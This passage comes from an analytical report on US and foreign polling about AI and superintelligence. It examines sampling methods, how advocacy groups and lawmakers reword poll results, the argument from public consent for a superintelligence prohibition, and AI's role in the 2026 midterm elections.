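| Oppose data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Probability | 70% (under 30) | 57–60% (30 and over) |
| Oppose data centres in their area | YouGov | Opt-in panel | 50% (under 30) | 62% (30 and over) |

On both subjects, young people were more negative than older people in the probability sample but less negative in the volunteer panel. This is especially striking for data centres, because the two pollsters found nearly the same figure for the whole population, 61% and 60%, within a few weeks of each other.

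Polls also differ on whether younger or older people are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, which dialled random telephone numbers, 81% of Gen Z and 66% of baby boomers expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In YouGov's May poll for CBS News (2026), younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

The probability samples deserve more weight, given the weaknesses of opt-in panels. In an extreme example Roser gives from another subject, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in poll that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked the same question on its randomly recruited panel.

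Probability samples also show young people's opinions changing quickly. In Pew's polls, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. In Gallup's, the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 27% to 47% over the same period. Among people aged 65 and over, 59% were more concerned than excited, so young people still aren't the most worried on every question.

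This casts some doubt on an earlier result from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, in which older people were more likely to oppose going ahead with superhuman AI. Part of that poll's sample came from a panel, however, and nobody has yet checked the age pattern for superhuman AI with a probability sample of similar quality to Pew's.

### Men, women and people who use AI

In the March Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women were very concerned about AI, compared with 32% of men. Women were also less likely than men to support developing high-level machine intelligence in the 2018 survey. Excitement differed by income, with 16% of people in households with incomes above $200,000 very excited about AI, compared with 4% in households below $50,000.

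People who use AI a lot think better of it. Annenberg divided respondents by how often they had used it in the past month.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be positive | 29% | 14% | 9% |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 29% | 40% | 54% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 60% | 60% | 64% |

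Heavy AI users were much more hopeful than non-users but were almost as likely to want more regulation. Their optimism may not come from using AI, since people who already like a technology are more likely to use it. According to Pew, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, but concern about AI did not fall.

People who say they know more about AI seem more likely to be very concerned about it, and also more likely to be excited. Among people who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned and 44% were at least somewhat excited. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 31% and 12%.

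### Outside the United States

The evidence from other countries is too limited to say whether people there want superintelligence more or less than Americans do. Most of it is about AI in general or human extinction.

Britons have also become more worried about AI, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of warnings in September 2026. But YouGov doesn't always ask Britons and Americans the same question. On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether human extinction from AI was a realistic or unrealistic prospect, whereas YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are about it. Someone might think extinction realistic but too distant to worry about, or unlikely but still frightening, so a difference between the two countries' answers could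 come entirely from the wording.

The European results on AI replacing politicians and the Chinese results on human extinction, described earlier, don't show whether people there want superintelligence. The Global Dialogues samples are too small to compare countries.

To compare countries properly, a pollster could start with the Future of Life Institute's 2025 question about developing superhuman AI, because its answer choices would make sense in most countries. Its introduction would need more work because it named American companies, and people in China or India may feel differently about superhuman AI from those companies than about the same technology developed in their own country.

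## How are the results used in debates about AI governance?

Campaign groups, lawmakers and journalists cite polls about AI as evidence of what the public wants done. The wording often changes between the questionnaire and the press release, and the change can matter more than the percentage. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its poll on superhuman AI three days before it published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

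### From a percentage to a "mandate"

On 19 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that its results gave policymakers and industry leaders a "clear mandate". The mandate it described was fairly mild: go forward cautiously, educate people, and involve scientific institutions that the public trusts. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for much more. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". (The Institute's website now dates the press release March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch on 22 October 2025.)

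The Institute's poll had classed respondents as "bought in" or "not bought in", and the Statement made buy-in a condition. In the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) cited the poll as proof that buy-in was missing. But respondents had only picked a statement about when, if ever, to develop superhuman AI. "Not bought in" is a poor label for the 34% who answered "only once it is safe", since many of them may object only to the timing.

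Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, went further in the same press release and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted from 100% the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The other 95% included the 64% who said never or not until it is safe, but the remaining 31 points came from people who had not opposed building it: 16% whose answers were ambiguous, 11% who would let development go ahead through normal business processes, and 4% in none of the groups. Tegmark may well be right about the 11%, since a person can want superhuman AI without wanting a race, but his claim is a guess about the other 20%.

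The blogger thezvi also changed the meaning of the 64% figure by writing, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, that the Institute's polling showed 64% agreement with the Statement. The poll did not show respondents the Statement or ask them whether public buy-in should be a condition.

That condition is also vague, because the Statement doesn't specify how much support would count as strong, in which countries, or who would measure it. Suppose scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone who had answered "only once it is safe" then supported building it. On the 2025 figures, 50% of Americans would be in favour and 30% would still say never. People could disagree about whether that is strong enough buy-in to lift the prohibition.

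At one count the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Signatories chose to sign, so their number doesn't measure public opinion. The Institute's stated aim was instead to publicize the growing number of experts and public figures who oppose a rush to superintelligence.

### How other groups use polls

In February 2026, pollsters did put something very close to the Statement to the public. *AI Principles* (2026) is the questionnaire behind a set of "pro-human" principles that the Future of Life Institute promotes. It covers 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. These are the answers to the principles on human control:

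| Principle | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 83% | 14% | 4% |
| Operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| AI must not be designed to copy itself, improve itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% | 18% | 6% |
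| Superintelligence should be prohibited until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely, with strong public support | 69% | 24% | 9% |

A large majority supported the prohibition, but it was the least popular of the five and had the most respondents who were unsure. The questions leading up to it don't define superintelligence.

Voters also read six pairs of opposing statements before they saw the principles. In each pair, Statement A was the case for human control or tighter rules. The last Statement A combined human control, child protection, privacy and accountability for companies, and 80% preferred it to the view that markets should decide what works. A voter who cared only about children's safety could have chosen it for that reason alone. The pairs included counterarguments, but reading six of them may still have made voters more likely to agree with the principles.

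The AI Policy Institute uses its polls to argue for mandatory safety standards instead of a ban, while the Future of Life Institute cites public opinion in support of a different policy. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 report also describes the same option in two ways. It uses "an outright ban" when reporting that the option lost to safety standards by 66% to 21%, and "a temporary ban" when reporting that it beat no regulation. A reader who saw only the first description would think voters had rejected a harsher policy than the one they were offered.

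The institute was more careful elsewhere. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways and reported the full range of support, from 59% to 78%, rather than only the highest figure. It also said that the size of the majority depended on the question.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made the broadest claim. Its memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) collects dozens of results and concludes that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". None of the polls in the memo shows that. The closest are the Future of Life Institute's results on expert-level AI and on a pause for advanced AI, and both allow development to go ahead once it is safe. The memo does document support for regulation well, across many pollsters and several years, though "crackdown" is Public Citizen's own word.

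The memo cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll that suggests public opinion is more complicated. In the poll, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with AI's advance. At least 42% must have held both views (66 + 76 − 100). Someone could reasonably hold both if they would prefer slower development but need to keep up with AI to earn a living.

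Campaigners sometimes slant a question but gain little from it. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Even with such an unappealing example, 20% chose protection and 21% were unsure.

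*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to shape AI policy, reports that the industry's political network, Leading the Future, gets money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president. The network argues that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. Its supporters can cite surveys that their opponents paid for, in which two thirds of voters preferred guardrails to a ban and two thirds of adults called solving science's major challenges a good reason to build superhuman AI.

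Public opinion is much less helpful to the network on state AI laws. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let states act until Congress does, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) said that an executive order on AI defied the will of voters in both Democratic- and Republican-leaning states.

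### The argument from consent

The strongest use of these polls is moral. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, put it this way in Hardin's press release: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The Institute had asked, he said, and people found it unacceptable. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Superintelligence would affect everyone, and might kill everyone.
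2. Nobody may expose people to a danger that large without their consent.
3. Most people do not want superintelligence built under present conditions.
4. So developers have no authority to build it.

Most people who think superintelligence is possible accept the first half of step 1. The second half is contested, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, points out that the developers themselves say the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, which makes it awkward for them to dispute that half. A developer who thinks the risk is negligible can still reject it.

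Step 2 needs some care, because if every person had a veto, nobody could build a power station. Some neighbour would always object to the risk. Societies usually handle this through law. An elected government sets the rules, and people who dislike them can vote for someone else. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, similarly asked for the public to have "a much stronger say" in such decisions, which is a good deal less than a veto.

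A prohibition affects everyone too. If superintelligence would cure diseases, some people would die waiting for it under a prohibition they may not have agreed to. Some signatories answer that cures don't require superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants rapid work on AI tools that cure diseases, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that controllable tools can bring AI's benefits more reliably. If they are right, a prohibition would sacrifice little. If some cures do need superintelligence, the case for a prohibition has to be that a society can lift it later but can't undo an extinction. The dispute then depends on how likely each outcome is, which no poll can establish.

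Step 3 is well supported for Americans, provided it keeps the words "under present conditions". It isn't established for humanity, because the Institute surveyed 2,000 people in a country with about 4% of the world's population. But the argument may not need a worldwide majority against superintelligence, since people who haven't been asked haven't given their consent. On this reading, developers have the burden of showing that people agree, and the poll is mainly evidence that they can't assume agreement.

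The conclusion is the hardest step to defend. Companies can build new products because the law permits it, and a survey result of 64% doesn't change the law. Defenders of the argument can reply that legal permission isn't moral authority, and that a legislature that hasn't yet considered the question hasn't approved anything. That is a good reason for lawmakers to consider the question, but it doesn't settle how they should decide it.

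Russell's reading of the Statement avoids most of these problems. He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". That demand would still hold even if most people wanted superintelligence tomorrow. His reading also leaves out the Statement's second condition, public buy-in, which isn't a safety measure.

### Objections to relying on polls

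Critics can say that respondents know too little about superintelligence for their answers to count. In the survey, 24% said they were unsure about a prohibition, and others who knew too little probably made up an answer on the spot. The Future of Life Institute replies that people who scored well on its knowledge test were more cautious, but that test partly measured worry. A better reply is that people can refuse a risk without understanding the engineering, just as patients can refuse surgery without understanding how it is done. But patients first get an explanation from a doctor, and a few sentences in an online survey are a poor substitute. If the public has no real opinion about superintelligence, companies also can't claim public support for building it.

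Sponsors choose the wording, as the examples above show, but they can't produce any result they like, so their polls are still useful if readers check the questions. Demand Progress, a campaign group, asked people to choose between faster AI progress with less government oversight and slower progress with more oversight. Oversight won by 54% to 23%. In Gallup's version of that trade-off, described earlier, people preferred rules to speed by about 80% to 9%. Support may have been lower in the Demand Progress poll because "government oversight" is less popular than "rules".

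Majorities can also be wrong about technology. A survey can't show whether a superintelligence would obey its operators, and the Statement sensibly leaves that question to scientists. But people's preferences depend on how dangerous they believe the technology is, so a mistaken public could block something safe or welcome something dangerous. Supporters of the consent argument can accept this, because a surgeon has to stop when a patient refuses an operation, even for bad reasons. The comparison is weaker when one person's refusal decides what happens to everyone else.

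The most practical objection is that rivals abroad may not stop. Public Citizen responds by citing an AI Policy Institute poll from July 2024, in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The careful option included the stated benefit of preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Some people who chose it were probably thinking about national security, which is also the main argument for racing. Americans' preferences are also not evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

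Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks the China argument has already failed. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) notes that California's law on frontier AI has applied since January and that many of the world's top AI companies are still there. This is fair evidence that one state's safety rules haven't driven the industry away within a year. But it is weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a prohibition on superintelligence, which would cost companies far more.

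### Do voters care enough to act on it?

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Politicians can safely ignore the view of a large majority if it never affects how those people vote, so campaigners need to show both what people prefer and that they care about it.

AI was not near the top of voters' priorities before the midterm elections of November 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported a Gallup poll in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. The economy also came first in the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which living costs were well ahead of AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named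 the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

However, Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Trahan relied on results like this when she wrote that candidates who promised rules on AI had obviously won.

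Both sets of figures can be right, because a voter can name several major factors but only one top issue. The 56% also combines AI with data centers, so it includes people who were worried about their electricity bills and had never thought about superintelligence. A voter who had already chosen a candidate for other reasons could easily say yes when a pollster asked about one more reason.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers a better test of whether opposition to data centers affects votes. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Data centers mattered less to them than party, although some may have had a Republican candidate who shared their view.

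Observers disagreed about how much AI had helped the Democrats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) connected the two views in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggesting that AI probably added to concerns that did influence votes, such as the economy and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. That is plausible but would be very hard to measure.

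The local ballot measures are stronger evidence, because voters were making a decision instead of answering a survey question. Merchant (2026) reported in *A generative election* that 40 of 41 measures on data centers went against the industry. The measures ranged from a ban in the city charter of Edgewater, Florida, to limits on companies seeking tax breaks in Perry, Ohio. Places where residents had organised against a data center were presumably more likely to hold a vote, so these towns don't represent the country.

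The measures also couldn't offer voters AI safety rules as an alternative, because a town can't write national AI policy. That alternative mattered most in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where support for banning a local data center fell by 19 points once the other option included such rules. Voters could reject a data center, but the result doesn't show what they would have accepted in exchange or what they think about the systems that run inside it.

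Campaign spending also makes the election results harder to interpret. By Gage's count, AI-focused political committees spent $72.3 million on the elections, with $44.4 million coming from groups favouring AI safety or opposing the power of technology companies and $27.9 million from the industry side. Two of the anti-industry groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but some would probably have lost anyway because the election had such a large swing.

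Using a chatbot doesn't mean that someone supports building superintelligence, though some people see wide use of AI as a sign that the public's worries are shallow. One person who gives up AI loses the benefit and has almost no effect on what companies build. Similarly, a driver can want stricter pollution limits and still drive to work. The Ipsos respondents who wanted AI to slow down and also felt a need to keep up were in a similar position. About half of American adults use chatbots, but measures of AI use depend on the question. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which either 8% or 40% of adults had used AI for information about elections.

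People who follow AI closely have overestimated how much others would care about it. In a survey about AI progress during 2025, 421 volunteers forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, but the actual share was about 0.6%, according to the research group Epoch AI. The share had been about 0.4% the year before, so the forecasters were right to expect a rise but greatly overestimated its size. Three quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from very advanced AI above 10%, and they may have expected other people to become as worried as they were. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reported that the staff of a group that forecasts rapid AI progress did better on this question than most.

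That result is now a year old, and AI was far more prominent in the 2026 campaign. Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Campaigners have also tried directly to make AI matter more to voters. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, uses polling to recommend talking about jobs and children, which are easier to cover in a 30-second advertisement than superintelligence.

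However, an issue can shape policy without deciding elections. Hashim expected the new Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI in early 2027, because Democrats had won large majorities and AI was one of their priorities. If that happens, people who voted based on the cost of living will have changed AI policy as a side effect.

### Polls in the dispute over pacing AI

In 2026 the debate moved from whether to build superintelligence to how fast companies should approach it. In the July letter, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the field down. In September, leaders of the main AI companies called for a slowdown. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next,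 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect the companies that asked for them.

The main arguments in this exchange don't depend on polls. The employees' letter matters because of what its signatories know about their own companies, and Sacks's reply is about motives. A poll can't show whether a rule would protect established companies. Two losing statements in the *AI Principles* questionnaire did present voters with a version of his argument, warning that heavy rules would favour established companies. Only 13% and 10% chose them, but each statement also made several other claims, so the figures don't show how persuasive this warning was.

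Journalists cited polls when covering the dispute. Ortutay and Sanders reported the AP-NORC finding on AI's pace alongside the company leaders' calls for a slowdown and Trump's objection to one. They also reported that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In mid-September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covered a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast, a lower share than in the five polls compared earlier.

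The view that AI is moving "too fast" is weak evidence of support for a proposal like Amodei's, because someone who holds it might want a 60-day wait, a ten-year halt or fewer chatbots in schools. The CBS News finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it is closer to what he proposed, though it doesn't show support for any particular mechanism.

Trahan drew the most specific conclusions from public opinion. She wants to strengthen her bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that independent evaluators work inside the largest AI companies and the government can pause a model when its developer hasn't dealt with a catastrophic risk. She presented the midterms as an instruction from voters to act, but the exit polls and ballot measures she cited were mostly about data centers, and neither covered evaluators or pauses. She could have made a better case from the AI Policy Institute's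 polls. In one from January 2025, 73% of Americans supported safety standards and government approval before companies release advanced models.
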